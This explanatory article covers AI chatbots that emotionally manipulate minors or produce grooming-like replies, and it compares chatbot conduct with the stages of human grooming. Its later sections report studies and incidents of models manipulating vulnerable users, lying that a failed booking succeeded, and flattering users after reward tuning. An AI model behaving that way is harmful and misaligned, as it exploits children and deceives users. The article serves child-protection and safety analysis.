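# Emotional manipulation and grooming of minors by AI chatbots on gaming and social platforms

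## What these chatbots are and what grooming means

An AI chatbot is a computer program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. Children and teenagers use chatbots for homework, games, stories and company. Some chatbots play a friend, a romantic partner or a television character, and a child may return to the same one every day for months. Since 2024, parents and state authorities in the United States have accused several companies of selling chatbots that drew minors into sexual or romantic conversations or encouraged them to harm themselves. Critics often call this "grooming", a word that child-protection workers first used for the conduct of human abusers.

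### How a chatbot produces a reply

Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from an enormous quantity of text, including books and websites. The model takes the conversation so far and calculates which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. The software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The choice is partly random, so the same message can get different replies. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, stresses that these models mimic human language without human understanding or experience, and that even their developers do not know in advance how a chatbot will answer. A companion app produces the sentence "I missed you" because those words are probable at that point in that sort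 of conversation, not because anyone missed the user.

One model can play many characters, called personas. A persona is set up by a system prompt, a text that the company inserts before the user's first message and that the user normally does not see. On Chai, a companion app, users create a persona without programming by filling in a name, an opening message, personality traits and a backstory. The model generates the character's later messages from the system prompt and the conversation so far, so a conversation that has turned romantic tends to stay romantic.

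A few lines of instruction can greatly change how a chatbot behaves. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants and one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Some participants talked to a version whose system prompt told it to pursue a hidden goal by specific manipulative means. Others talked to a version that also had a hidden goal but was not told to use those means and was told not to deceive. The model produced manipulative replies when the researchers told it to. A safety test of a model under one set of instructions is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave under a persona that a stranger wrote.

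### Where minors meet them

A companion chatbot is built or used mainly for friendship, romance or role-play rather than for tasks. Character.AI, Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz let users chat with existing characters or make new ones, and PolyBuzz advertises more than 20 million characters. Replika gives each user a single companion, which it markets as "The AI companion who cares". De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) note in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* that these apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and, in some cases, advertising, all of which reward longer use.

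In October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, the free conversation with a persona that made the service well known, by 25 November (Fortune, 2025). Teenagers can still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* explains that in a Story, the user picks two or three characters, a genre and a premise, and then steers the plot by making choices. Evidence from before 25 November 2025 describes a product that the company has since closed to users it identifies as minors. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

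Social networks place chatbots where teenagers already message their friends, so a teenager can start talking to one without looking for a companion or installing anything. Snapchat's My AI appears in the app's list of chats, and users can ask it questions or just talk. Meta has offered an assistant and AI characters in its messaging services, and has let users design their own characters.

For decades, game characters have spoken to players in lines scripted by writers, and players have chosen their replies from fixed options. When a language model generates the character's lines, the player can type or say anything and get a new reply, such as a hint about the game or small talk. On multiplayer platforms such as Roblox, players also talk to human strangers, so a child may talk to a program and an unknown adult in the same session.

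General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude help with homework, searches, writing and code. Users can also talk to them about personal matters, such as a quarrel with a parent, and many young users treat an assistant as a confidant. In one British survey of teenagers that JCOTS cites, most preferred ChatGPT as their "companion". OpenAI now automatically places users in a version of ChatGPT with stronger protections and additional parental controls if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

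The importance of the product category is disputed. JCOTS concludes that lawmakers gain little by separating "AI companions" from other chatbots that people happen to use for companionship, because the risks come from the underlying technology and design features that both share. This is a persuasive argument about whom a law should cover, but it does not mean the products are equally risky. JCOTS also cites a study in which companion chatbots responded appropriately to adolescents' mental health emergencies far less often than general-purpose chatbots did.

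### What grooming means

The concept of grooming dates from the early 1980s, when police noticed that child sexual abusers from outside the family sought out organisations that served children and made preparations before committing any offence. Researchers have disagreed since then about what the term covers. *Toward a Universal Definition of Child Sexual Grooming* (Winters, Kaylor and Jeglic, 2021) reviews the definitions and proposes defining grooming as a deceptive process that abusers use to make sexual contact with a minor easier while avoiding detection. The process may run from choosing and isolating a child to keeping the child silent after the abuse.

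Winters and her co-authors covered only in-person grooming. *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation* (Greijer and Doek, 2025) describes grooming more broadly, as building a relationship with a child, in person or through digital technology, to facilitate sexual contact. An interagency group that included UNICEF, Interpol and Europol approved the text. Greijer and Doek see no reason to require a physical meeting, since an offender who talks a child into sending sexual images has already abused that child.

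Grooming is hard to spot while it is going on. It is normal for an adult to give a child a present or play a childish game, and only the purpose behind it makes it grooming. Winters and colleagues report from earlier experiments that people who learn that abuse took place tend to overestimate how easily they would have predicted it. Grooming can also be quick. Greijer and Doek cite police evidence that online offenders often skip the long courtship and concentrate on gaining leverage over a child.

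Under all these definitions, the groomer is a person with a goal. A language model has no sexual interest in a child and no plan to meet one, but its replies can still follow the familiar order of flattery and shared confidences, then secrecy, then sexual talk. The definition from Winters and colleagues gives some support to judging this pattern of behaviour rather than the state of mind behind it. They deliberately left out conscious planning, because some offenders may not recognise their own motives until late in the process. But they also insist that a definition must name sexual abuse as the intended outcome, and a chatbot has no intentions. "Grooming-like" is therefore the more accurate term for a chatbot's replies. In grooming proper, a person builds a child's trust, and often secrecy and isolation, in ways that prepare the child for abuse or exploitation.

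For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) showed eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology excerpts from real Character.AI conversations donated by users aged 13 to 21. Both groups raised grooming-like language as a risk. Parents tended to react to a single event, such as a flirtatious line, while the experts looked for repetition over time. The experts' approach matches what researchers know about human grooming, in which a single message rarely reveals much. Interviews with 21 people cannot establish how common grooming-like language is in these conversations.

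### Persuasion, support and emotional manipulation

Benign persuasion gives people reasons they are free to reject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts this with manipulation, which it describes as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Coercion forcibly restricts a person's choices.

The awareness test works well for hidden advertising but badly for guilt trips. A teenager who says goodnight and receives the reply "You're leaving already?" can see that the message is meant to make them feel guilty for leaving. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) raises this objection to theories that treat manipulation as covert influence, noting that people call guilt trips and nagging manipulative even though both happen openly. Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery, which induces a faulty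 belief or an unwarranted emotion, or as pressure that stops short of coercion. Each theory misses cases that another covers. An appeal to emotion is also not always manipulative. For example, a graphic warning about smoking frightens people about something they have good reason to fear.

De Freitas and colleagues offer a narrower definition that a researcher can apply to a transcript. They count a message as manipulative if it comes after the user has clearly signalled a wish to leave, invokes a specific emotion such as guilt or fear of missing out, and attempts to override that wish. They designed the definition for goodbyes, but the central idea applies more widely. Emotional manipulation is the use of guilt, fear, neediness or similar appeals to override what a person has decided, or would choose on reflection.

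Emotional support can sound almost identical to manipulation. "I am here for you" is an example of relational style, language that signals a personal bond, and it may comfort a lonely child without pushing the child towards anything. Support leaves the user's decision alone or helps the user act on it, and sometimes it directs a child to a parent or counsellor. De Freitas and colleagues give an example of manipulation that uses the same warmth to pressure a user who has already decided to leave: "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave."

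Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which lies in the attempt to bypass a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, which occurs if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. A guilt-tripping message to a 13-year-old is a process harm even if the child ignores it. In their studies, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much participants changed their beliefs or behaviour, so the number of manipulative messages in a child's chat history is a poor measure of outcome harm.

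### Three risks that public debate mixes

A chatbot's replies may follow a grooming-like pattern with a user who has said they are a child, whether or not the user started it. No human offender needs to be involved. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of 35,390 conversation excerpts shared by Replika users. In some, the chatbot introduced the harmful content, and in others it went along with what the user brought up. Users chose which conversations to make public, so the excerpts cannot show how often this happens or whether it led anyone to self-harm.

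Emotional pressure to keep talking is a different problem, and it can arise in conversations with no sexual content. The concern is that users will lose sleep, neglect friendships and become emotionally dependent, which means relying on a chatbot for comfort in a way that they find hard to reduce or that crowds out other support. The pressure has a commercial explanation, since companies earn more when users stay longer. JCOTS adds that a design can have these effects even if no developer intended them.

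Human offenders also groom children on these platforms, sometimes using AI as a tool. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) lists grooming, coercion and sexual extortion among the crimes that AI has helped people commit. *AI and Online Sexual Exploitation*, from the child-protection charity Terre des Hommes Netherlands, reports the same crimes and adds trafficking. An offender may also use no AI and find children on the platform, writing to them through a game's ordinary chat.

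Designers of safety tests have begun to separate these problems. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks for language models, has one category for predators who ask an AI to help them win a minor's trust and another for emotional dependency, where the user is often a minor and the model's reply either reinforces the reliance or fails to point towards human help. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026), which compares several such classifications, codes the predator category by the user's intent and the dependency category by the user's state. A filter that searches for malicious requests will therefore miss a lonely 14-year-old's dependency on a chatbot, and retraining a companion chatbot will not stop an adult who contacts children directly. The risks can also overlap on platforms where anyone may publish a persona, because an adult can write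 a character designed to court children and have the model converse with them.

There are several kinds of evidence on these risks. Theories of trust and adolescent development can explain why a child might be susceptible, but they don't show that any child was harmed. Randomised experiments can establish whether a certain kind of chatbot language changes what people do, although the participants are usually adults and the conversations short. In simulated-minor tests, adult researchers pose as children and record the replies, which shows what a product can produce but not how often real children receive such replies. Researchers use surveys to estimate how many young people use chatbots and for what. Donated conversations contain real exchanges, but only from people willing to share them. Lawsuits provide the most detailed accounts of individual children, but a complaint contains one side's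 allegations, and a settlement leaves them unproven. Internal company documents, where courts or journalists have obtained them, can show what a company knew and what it chose to allow.

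## How trust forms and why adolescents are susceptible

Psychologists developed most of the relevant theories before today's chatbots existed, to explain how people treat pets, gods, television presenters and one another. The theories yield fairly specific predictions about teenagers and companion chatbots, but researchers have tested only some of these predictions on adolescents.

### Seeing a person in a program

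The best-known account of anthropomorphism, *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007), proposes three causes to explain why people attribute human feelings and intentions to things at some times and not at others.

People see human qualities in chatbots partly because knowledge about humans comes easily to mind and seems to fit. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, describes how people start from what they know about themselves and other humans when they guess at what goes on inside something else. This knowledge seems to fit chatbots unusually well because they write in the first person and answer what the user has just said. Until recently, only people could hold such a conversation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls the resulting impression of a mind "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces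 in clouds. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, already credited it with understanding. *Anthropomorphizing Technology* adds that knowing the other party is a computer may not be enough to stop the reaction.

Epley and his co-authors call the second cause effectance motivation, the wish to understand one's surroundings and have some control over them. In Chicago Booth's *Are You Looking at Me*, Epley gives the example of people who get angry at a car that won't start but don't wonder about its mind when it does. A chatbot's replies to the same message vary, so a teenager who gets a flat answer after a warm one may well look for a mood behind it.

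Sociality motivation, the desire for contact and affiliation, matters most for companion chatbots. The theory predicts that people who feel cut off from others will see more human qualities in nonhuman things. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* summarises supporting studies, in which people who felt more disconnected were more likely to describe pets as thoughtful and sympathetic, and reminding people of their social ties made them anthropomorphise less. A teenager who has just fallen out with friends should therefore see a chatbot as more human than they otherwise would.

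The evidence is mixed. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* reports that, among 217 adults, lonelier people anthropomorphised more, as the theory predicts, but so did people with more social ties. The theory may hold for feeling lonely but not for having few contacts, in which case having many friends does not necessarily protect a child.

### From conversation to attachment

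Friends grow close partly by trading similarly personal confidences, which psychologists call reciprocal self-disclosure. Each exchange makes the next easier, and it also protects both friends, since each knows something the other would not want repeated. A chatbot persona can return a confidence immediately by inventing a childhood memory. *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI* (Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker, 2026), an opinion article in a paediatrics journal, cites decades of research in which people gave humanlike computers the attention and reciprocity they would give another person. A teenager can therefore be expected to reveal more to a persona that appears to confide in them than to one that only asks questions. But the persona's invented secrets give the teenager no protection, and the article warns that companies could use the teenager's real ones to target advertising.

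Feeling heard is the sense that someone has taken in what you said and cares about it. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) cites research in which adults who use chatbots with a warm, personal style report that the conversations ease their loneliness because they feel heard. A reply can produce this feeling by restating the user's trouble accurately and kindly, which language models do well. A teenager who feels heard will probably come back when upset, even if the advice was ordinary. The danger is confusing being heard with being agreed with, since a good listener sometimes tells you that you are wrong. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist interviewed for Stanford University's *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix*, describes relationships with companion chatbots as "frictionless", without the rough spots of a normal friendship, and worries that they give adolescents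 a distorted idea of intimacy.

Viewers can also feel that they know a television presenter who has never heard of them. Researchers call such one-sided bonds parasocial, and loneliness seems to encourage them. *Older adults' social responses to AI virtual humans in digital kinship contexts* cites a finding that lonelier older viewers of shopping channels were more likely to form one with the hosts. Unlike a presenter, a chatbot answers, and it may bring up what the user wrote yesterday. The bond is still one-sided, because only the teenager can miss the other party or be hurt by it. Teenagers would probably form stronger attachments to chatbots than to presenters, and feel real distress when a company alters or withdraws a persona. Radesky and her colleagues note that a company could also exploit the bond by putting the chatbot behind a paywall.

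Social compensation theory holds that people look online for what they lack offline. Kim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which loneliness predicted more social networking, and a study in which adolescents and young adults who sought social support from chatbots were lonelier than those who did not. In their own experiment, the 11- to 15-year-olds who preferred a chatbot with a warm relational style had poorer relationships with family and friends. Fear of rejection may partly explain this, since lonely people tend to watch for slights and withdraw from face-to-face contact, and a companion chatbot is unlikely to reject them.

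None of this establishes whether lonely teenagers turn to chatbots, heavy use crowds out friends, or each feeds the other. In its simplest form, social compensation is beneficial, because a person who lacks company finds some. The parents and experts interviewed by Yu and colleagues saw value in letting teenagers use a character to rehearse real relationships, provided the conversation suited their age. Compensation becomes harmful if it worsens the lack of company, for example because a shy 14-year-old stops practising the conversations that would have led to friends. Researchers would have to follow the same teenagers for months or years to find out how often that happens.

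### What is different in adolescence

Adults anthropomorphise and get attached too. The case for special concern about adolescents rests on differences of degree.

Young adolescents care intensely about what their peers think of them. Radesky and her colleagues argue that phrases such as "I understand you" exploit a teenager's drive to attach to peers and belong. If that is right, a chatbot's approval should matter more to a 13-year-old than to a 35-year-old, especially when the persona is a classmate or a slightly older boyfriend. In the study by Yu and colleagues, parents and experts considered the character's age and the age gap between character and user when they judged how risky a conversation was.

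Adolescents are also still learning to work out what other people think and want. A child can pick up clues from a human stranger's face, tone of voice or reputation, but a text chatbot offers none of these. The motives that matter belong to the company that designed the chatbot, so a teenager who looks for a hidden motive in the persona will not find one. Seeing through a flattering persona therefore takes some understanding of how a business earns money from attention, which even a 12-year-old who is good at spotting false friends may lack.

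Children and adolescents have limited knowledge of AI. Radesky and colleagues cite a study of 6- to 10-year-olds in which 46% believed that an AI assistant could think, 65% that it could be a friend and 41% that they could trust it with a secret. That study, published in 2021, asked about a voice assistant and predates the widespread use of today's chatbots. Among older children, some middle-school pupils thought that ChatGPT was always correct. Kim and colleagues cite work suggesting that adolescents under 15 are particularly prone to anthropomorphism, with some describing chatbots as friends much like their human ones.

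Vasan adds a biological reason. The prefrontal cortex, which is involved in impulse control and emotional regulation, is still developing in the teenage years, and teenagers are more inclined to act on impulse and form intense attachments. This is true of every teenager, so it cannot explain why one becomes dependent on a chatbot and another loses interest. Differences in loneliness and family relationships are more likely explanations.

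Vasan says that teenagers know AI companions are fantasy. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, the philosophers and ethicists Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) explain how someone can know this and still be deeply moved. They draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton's theory that people engage with fiction by playing a game of make-believe. For example, a viewer of a horror film feels afraid without believing that there is a snake in the room. Adults with chatbot partners describe something similar, and one compared the experience to reading romance novels.

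Unlike a novel, a chatbot's story need not end, and its text responds to the user's actual life. It also arrives in an interface that looks like the one the user's friends write in. Voinea and her colleagues call this "leaky" fiction and expect children and teenagers to be among those who find it hardest to keep the boundary between fiction and reality. Their argument is philosophical and includes no measurements of young users. One practical consequence is that a notice that the character is not real, which corrects a false belief, may do much less for a teenager who never held that belief and is attached anyway.

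### How human offenders groom

Child-protection researchers have described grooming as a process that also relies on attention, trust and a child's unmet needs. The Sexual Grooming Model divides this process into five stages. *Validation of the Sexual Grooming Model of Child Sexual Abusers* (Winters, Jeglic and Kaylor, 2020) tested the model by asking 18 researchers who had published on grooming to rate the relevance of each stage and of 77 possible grooming behaviours drawn from 51 articles and books. The study kept each item that at least 78% of these experts rated relevant, which left all five stages and 42 of the behaviours.

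| Stage | What the offender does |
|---|---|
| Victim selection | Looks for a child who is lonely, insecure, poorly supervised or distant from parents |
| Gaining access and isolation | Joins organisations that serve children, wins over the family, arranges time alone, separates the child from friends and relatives |
| Trust development | Gives attention, compliments and rewards, joins in games, treats the child as special |
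| Desensitisation | Brings sexual topics into conversation and gradually increases physical contact |
| Maintenance after abuse | Encourages secrecy, presents the abuse as normal, makes the child feel responsible, threatens abandonment |

The experts rejected most of the openly aggressive behaviours on the list. Only 17% thought physical force was relevant to grooming, and 11% thought being mean to the child was. An adult who is grooming a child usually seems kind. The offender may skip stages, go through them out of order, or return to building trust if the child resists.

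Parents and moderators can use the model as a list of warning signs. *Sexual Grooming Stages & Red Flags* (2025), by the Australian child-protection charity Bravehearts, sets out the same five stages for that purpose. A single sign means little on its own. In *Stages of Sexual Grooming* (Winters and Jeglic, 2016), each participant read one of six descriptions of an adult's behaviour, covering different stages of the process, and participants rated the adult as equally likely to be an abuser whichever description they read. The validation study recommends concern when several of the behaviours occur together, or when they are frequent or severe.

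In the model's validation study, experts chose from a list supplied by the researchers, who did not check it against actual cases of abuse. Later research with survivors has begun to fill that gap. In one study, listed in a bibliography from the National Children's Advocacy Center in the United States, survivors reported grooming behaviours in nearly all cases. The validation study also excluded online grooming, so comparing the model with chatbots takes it well beyond the setting its creators had in mind.

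### How far chatbots match the stages

The comparison fails at victim selection, because an offender looks for a vulnerable child, whereas a companion app is open to anyone who signs up. Vulnerable children may still be overrepresented among the app's keenest users, because they choose it themselves. The model's list of vulnerable children includes those who are lonely or not close to their parents, and these teenagers would also be expected to seek out a chatbot under social compensation theory.

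A chatbot can reach a child more easily than a human offender, who has to get near the child and often has to charm the parents first. The chatbot is available on the child's phone at any hour, and Radesky and her co-authors describe age checks on such products as minimal or absent. Parents also lose a warning sign, because no adult is hanging around their child.

Trust development is the grooming stage that chatbot behaviour matches most closely. The experts' list includes affection, compliments, frequent contact and shared games, all of which companion apps sell. *Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), a British report on chatbots and violence against women and girls, compares this with "love-bombing", in which an abuser showers someone with affection early on to create dependence. It cites a legal case against Replika alleging that the company designed the chatbot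 to send very intimate messages early to get users hooked. Of all the stages, however, this one is the weakest evidence of grooming, because good friends and kind relatives behave in the same way.

Isolation is a weaker match. A chatbot cannot take a child on an overnight trip, but it can produce messages that discourage the child from confiding in family. McGlynn and colleagues argue that some chatbots do this, though their main example comes from a death that is the subject of a lawsuit. A child can also become isolated without such messages, by spending evenings with a persona. The result may be similar, but a moderator searching the chat for hostile remarks about parents would not find any.

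MindSite News' *A Pediatrician's Warning* (2026) reports a paediatrician's view that chatbots tell users how special they are and often encourage them to keep the relationship private, exactly as human predators do. An offender asks for secrecy to avoid being caught, whereas a language model probably produces "this is our secret" because such lines are common in the kind of story it is continuing. Parents and friends may not see the conversation, but the company operating the chatbot usually has a full record and could notice the pattern. To do so, however, a person or software would have to read a child's most private messages.

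Chatbot behaviour can partly match the desensitisation stage of grooming. Of the ten behaviours on the experts' list for this stage, four consist entirely of talk, such as sexual jokes or questions about the child's experience, and a chatbot can reproduce them, but three require touch. The pace can also differ. A skilled offender retreats when a child objects, but some Replika users quoted by McGlynn and colleagues complained that the chatbot kept making sexual advances after they had told it to stop. Their report classes this as sexual harassment, which describes such cases better than grooming does.

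The last stage assumes that abuse has already happened, but its language also appears in ordinary chats. The experts' list includes declarations of love and hints of abandonment, which resemble the guilt-inducing goodbye messages that De Freitas and his colleagues studied. Offenders use this language to keep a victim silent and available, while in a companion app it keeps a user online.

### Can something without intentions groom?

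The comparison with human grooming leaves out purpose, which many would consider the defining feature of grooming and which a chatbot lacks. A chatbot also has no body, so it cannot commit the physical abuse that in-person grooming prepares for. On this view, "grooming" is a misleading metaphor when applied to software because it leads people to imagine a predator inside it.

Winters and colleagues note that some offenders may not recognise their own motives, but this only slightly weakens the objection, because those offenders still have motives and a language model does not. The objection that a chatbot has no physical aim is weaker, since Greijer and Doek's guidelines count online exploitation as abuse even if no meeting takes place.

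A 13-year-old cannot see the intentions behind a message, whether a person or a chatbot wrote it, and responds to the words. Radesky and her colleagues argue along these lines that grooming by AI can have psychological effects similar to those of human grooming, particularly because the chatbot can tailor its messages to the user. They add that adolescents learn what romance and sex should be like partly from experience, so a chatbot that behaves aggressively may teach them to accept aggression.

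The evidence for similar effects is indirect. The study that Radesky and her co-authors cite links online grooming to shame, depression, anxiety and suicidality, but the groomers were human. Part of that harm may come from blackmail, fear of the offender, or discovering that a trusted person was lying. If those are the main causes, a chatbot would do less harm than a human groomer, but it would do about as much if the harm comes from the sexual attention and the dependence. Finding out would require studying children who have had such conversations with chatbots.

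The objection is right about the wording, but it gives no reason to think the child is safe. It also matters legally. In England and Wales, only "a person aged 18 or over" can commit most child sexual offences, as McGlynn and colleagues point out, and there may be no such person when a chatbot starts the conversation.

### Whether responsibility passes to the designers

If the program cannot be blamed, the obvious people to blame are those who built and sold it. Hartman, the paediatrician in the MindSite News article, calls chatbots "active perpetrators, not passive hosts of content", and wants companies held accountable on that ground. The distinction from hosting is persuasive, because a social network that carries a stranger's message did not write it, whereas a chatbot company's own system generated the words. But "perpetrator" attributes agency to the software, which the argument about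 intent has just ruled out.

Voinea and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming a perpetrator. They start from the principle that people are morally responsible for even unintended harm from what they make if a reasonably prudent person could have foreseen it and taken steps to prevent it. They then compare novelists, game developers and chatbot companies. A novelist controls every word but cannot see how readers respond or change the book once they have it. Game developers can watch how people play and issue updates. A chatbot company has the least control over any particular sentence, because the user helps steer the conversation, but it can monitor conversations closely and change the product at any time. When Replika's chatbots harassed users, for example, the company reduced their capacity for erotic role-play.

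Voinea and her co-authors argue that a company can be morally to blame for harm its chatbot causes if it could foresee that type of harm, even though no one can predict what the chatbot will write to a particular child. The company cannot know which user will become attached, but it can expect that some will, especially if it designed the chatbot to seem like a caring person. Voinea and her co-authors do not blame companies for unforeseeable harms or demand that companies eliminate all risk. If serious harms keep recurring despite real efforts to prevent them, they think withdrawing the product may be right. They say explicitly that legal blame may not follow from moral blame.

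Their comparison works less well on platforms where users write the personas. Someone who publishes a jealous, possessive boyfriend for others to chat with is a kind of author, and bears some responsibility if the character was plainly meant for children. The company still decides whether to publish the character and whether a 13-year-old's account can open it.

How much blame a company deserves also depends on what else it could have built. Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Emotionally Deceptive by Design* argues that any chatbot could be less humanlike by default without necessarily becoming less useful. Radesky and her colleagues would allow warmth in products for minors where it serves a purpose such as tutoring, but not where its only purpose is to create attachment. If a homework helper works as well without saying "I missed you", the company can be asked to justify keeping the phrase.

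## How training and product design can produce manipulation

A chatbot can produce manipulative replies without any intent to harm. Somebody may have told the model to play a manipulative character, or the company may have tuned it towards replies that earn good ratings or keep users talking. Features such as memory and notifications can make the problem worse by prolonging use.

### Playing a possessive partner

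*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author who can write many characters. To predict how a story will continue, the model has to learn how people with particular traits behave. In one example, a model completes a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a job reference. David secretly wants the job himself, so he gives her a lukewarm reference. The model writes this because a rival protecting his own chances makes a plausible story, not because of any hostility toward Linda.

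Developers then train the model to answer as a helpful assistant, but companion apps depend on its ability to play other characters. If a persona description calls for a jealous boyfriend, the model is likely to express suspicion of the user's friends and hurt at every goodbye, whether the user is 35 or 13. Even if a user mentions their age, the most likely next line in a romance may still be one the boyfriend would say. Safety training makes the model more likely to drop the role, but it does not always succeed.

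Companies also write such characters themselves. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites a companion in the Grok app, released by xAI, that pushed flirtatious and sexually explicit role-play. The iPhone version of the app was reportedly rated for ages 12 and over at the time.

Some roles are riskier than others for a chatbot to play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models answer questions in up to 275 roles and recorded the models' internal activity. The main difference between roles was how closely they resembled the default assistant, with reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. The researchers then gave a model a role, followed by a harmful request. The model complied more often in roles further from the assistant, though the correlation was only moderate. "Angel"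 and "demon" were about equally far away, but the demon gave more harmful answers. A companion app could therefore offer a kind grandmother with less risk than a possessive boyfriend, even though both differ from the assistant that the developers trained most carefully.

### Tuning towards replies that keep people talking

Companies commonly tune their chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of replies and pick the better one. The company uses their choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores replies, and then adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The company can also use cheaper signals than paid raters, such as whether users click thumbs-up or write back.

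A chatbot tuned for the score alone could end up repeating a few high-scoring replies. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the best trade-off between reward and penalty as a formula:

P_new(y | x) = P_old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the conversation so far and y is a possible reply. P_old and P_new are the probabilities of that reply before and after tuning, and r is its reward. The number β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets tuning change the probabilities more to increase reward. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. Z is the total of P_old × exp(r / β) over all possible replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 100%.

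In a hypothetical example, a user says goodnight, and the chatbot can reply only with a plain goodbye or a guilt appeal. The company sets the reward for each reply to the share of users who keep talking after it, and β to 0.1.

| | Plain goodbye | Guilt appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before tuning | 90% | 10% |
| Reward (share of users who keep talking) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| exp(reward / 0.1) | 1.65 | 12.18 |
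| Old probability × exp(reward / 0.1) | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| Probability after tuning (divided by the total, 2.70) | 55% | 45% |

The guilt appeal rises from one reply in ten to nearly one in two, and the overall share of users who keep talking doubles from 7% to 14%. Nobody told the chatbot to make people feel guilty, but the reward counts a user who stayed out of guilt the same as one who was enjoying the conversation. The outcome depends heavily on β. The guilt appeal would make up only 23% of replies at a β of 0.2, but 86% at 0.05.

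Because the formula applies to each conversation separately, tuning can make a chatbot treat users differently. Suppose that guilt appeals keep 60% of users who have said they are lonely, but work no better than a plain goodbye on everyone else. With β at 0.1, those users would get a guilt appeal about 96% of the time, while everyone else would still get one 10% of the time.

Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula helps show when tuning makes a behaviour more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that an unwanted behaviour increases if the original model's highest-scoring replies show it more often than its other replies do. Under this formula, tuning can amplify only what the model already does, so a guilt appeal that is 0% likely before tuning stays at 0%. A persona can raise the starting likelihood. If a jealous character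 made the guilt appeal 50% likely before tuning, the same reward would raise that to 88%.

### From Chai's experiment to OpenAI's withdrawn update

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, March 2023) describes in detail how the company behind Chai trained a chatbot for engagement. The company started with a version of GPT-J, a small model by today's standards, that had been tuned on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made the chatbot bland. It then trained a reward model on users' behaviour. In the main version, a reply counted as engaging if the user went on to send more messages.

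Irvine and colleagues used the reward model to choose replies rather than to retune the chatbot. For each message, the chatbot generated four candidate replies, and the app showed the user the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that this method, called best-of-N selection, favours high-scoring behaviour in much the same way as tuning does. If 10% of candidates were guilt appeals and these always scored highest, a user would see a guilt appeal 34% of the time with four candidates and 81% with 16.

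In live tests on Chai's users, the method made conversations up to 70% longer. In a separate 30-day test, the best version kept 30% more new users than the same chatbot without a reward model. That version predicted both whether the user would continue and whether they would accept the reply without asking for another. A version that predicted only continuation produced longer conversations but improved retention by just 12%. A company that wants users to come back next month therefore has some commercial reason to avoid replies that annoy them. The researchers measured engagement, so their results show that this kind of selection can increase it, but not that it made Chai's characters manipulative.

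In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model trained on user feedback would learn to manipulate users. They repeatedly tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-style conversations, the simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and approved of replies that encouraged them. The model learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. In another scenario, where a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users their booking had succeeded.

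The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while giving the others appropriate advice. It could identify the vulnerable users from background text that described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although the effect also appeared without such an explicit description. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss harm to a small group of children.

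Countermeasures worked only partly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking scenario the model stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of making one. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests, often showed no change. No real people took part, and the researchers deliberately built in feedback that rewarded harm. The experiment shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how many real users give it.

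OpenAI had a similar problem with real users after updating GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

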